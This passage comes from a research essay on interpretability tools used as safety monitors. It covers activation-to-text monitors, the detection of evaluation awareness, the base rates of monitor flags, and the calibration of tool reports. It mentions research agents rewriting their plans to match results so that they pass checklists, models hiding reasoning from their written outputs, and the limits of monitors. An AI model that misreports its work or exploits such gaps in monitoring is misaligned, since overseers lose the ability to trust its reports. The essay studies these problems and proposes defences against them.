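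Bai and colleagues compared each plan with the code and found that 23.3% of outputs departed from their plans. But their checklist used the final version of each plan, so an agent that rewrote its plan to match its results could pass. A dated history of the plan would reveal such rewrites.

Their evaluator also made up to three attempts to find suitable new models or data on which to test each finding. Every attempt should be reported, because each one gives a false hypothesis another chance to pass by luck. The new test also has to be demanding. In some cases the evaluator checked only whether early layers had a similar general function in another model, which the human experts considered insufficient.

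### Text translations in monitors

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining how networks work. It has shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, as Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. For instance, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its outputs and written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

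Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether Opus 4.6 recognises evaluations by translating the activations at 50 random points in each transcript and flagging the transcript if any translation referred to an evaluation. This rule can catch a brief sign of recognition, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If each translation had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would have at least one. The test flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

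Nobody can observe directly whether the model thinks it is in a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. Among other expected changes, it fell when they made the scenarios more realistic. This supports the measure, but it would also fall if the translations were responding to artificial-looking text, whether or not the model had concluded anything from that text.

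A monitor can be useful even if it isn't reliable enough to use alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 100,000 conversations involve hidden misconduct, and a monitor flags 80% of these and 4% of the rest. It flags 80 conversations with misconduct and 3,996 without, so only about 2% of flagged conversations involve misconduct. A flag therefore justifies a closer look, but not a conclusion. On its own, the monitor would miss 20 cases. But if people reading the outputs had already caught 70 of the 100, and the monitor caught 80% of the remaining 30, only six would be missed.

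### What a tool should report

A tool should report which rival explanations have not been ruled out, which tests each explanation failed, and a calibrated probability, so that readers can update properly. In the Russian case, one rival explanation was that the word "vodka" in the prompt had triggered the switch, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". Another was that the translations mention foreign languages at random, but they almost never mentioned a language other than the one in the reply.

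The early mentions of Russian and the discovery of the faulty data also fit at least one other explanation. The data might have taught the model to connect certain styles of English directly with replies in Russian, without inferring anything about the user. A report should include such alternatives alongside the favoured explanation. It should also include failures of the favoured explanation, such as the unsuccessful attempts to change the rabbit to a mouse.

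A tool is calibrated if about 70% of the claims to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 are true, and likewise for other probabilities. If only half of those claims are true, readers should treat its 0.7 as 0.5. Calibration alone doesn't make a tool useful, because one that assigns 0.5 to every claim is perfectly calibrated if half of them are true, but doesn't help readers tell which ones. Pass-or-fail verdicts also lose information, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their checklists forced definite decisions when the evidence was mixed.

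The tool's output should also include the share of true claims in its calibration set. Suppose half of them were true, and the tool assigns 0.7 to a new claim. A reader who thinks that only a fifth of such claims are true for the network in question should have a credence of about 0.37, as in the earlier calculation. Calibration may also differ between kinds of claim. Researchers can calibrate the tool on claims about a text by reading the text, but for claims about a model's hidden reasoning they need models whose reasoning they already know, such as ones with planted mechanisms.
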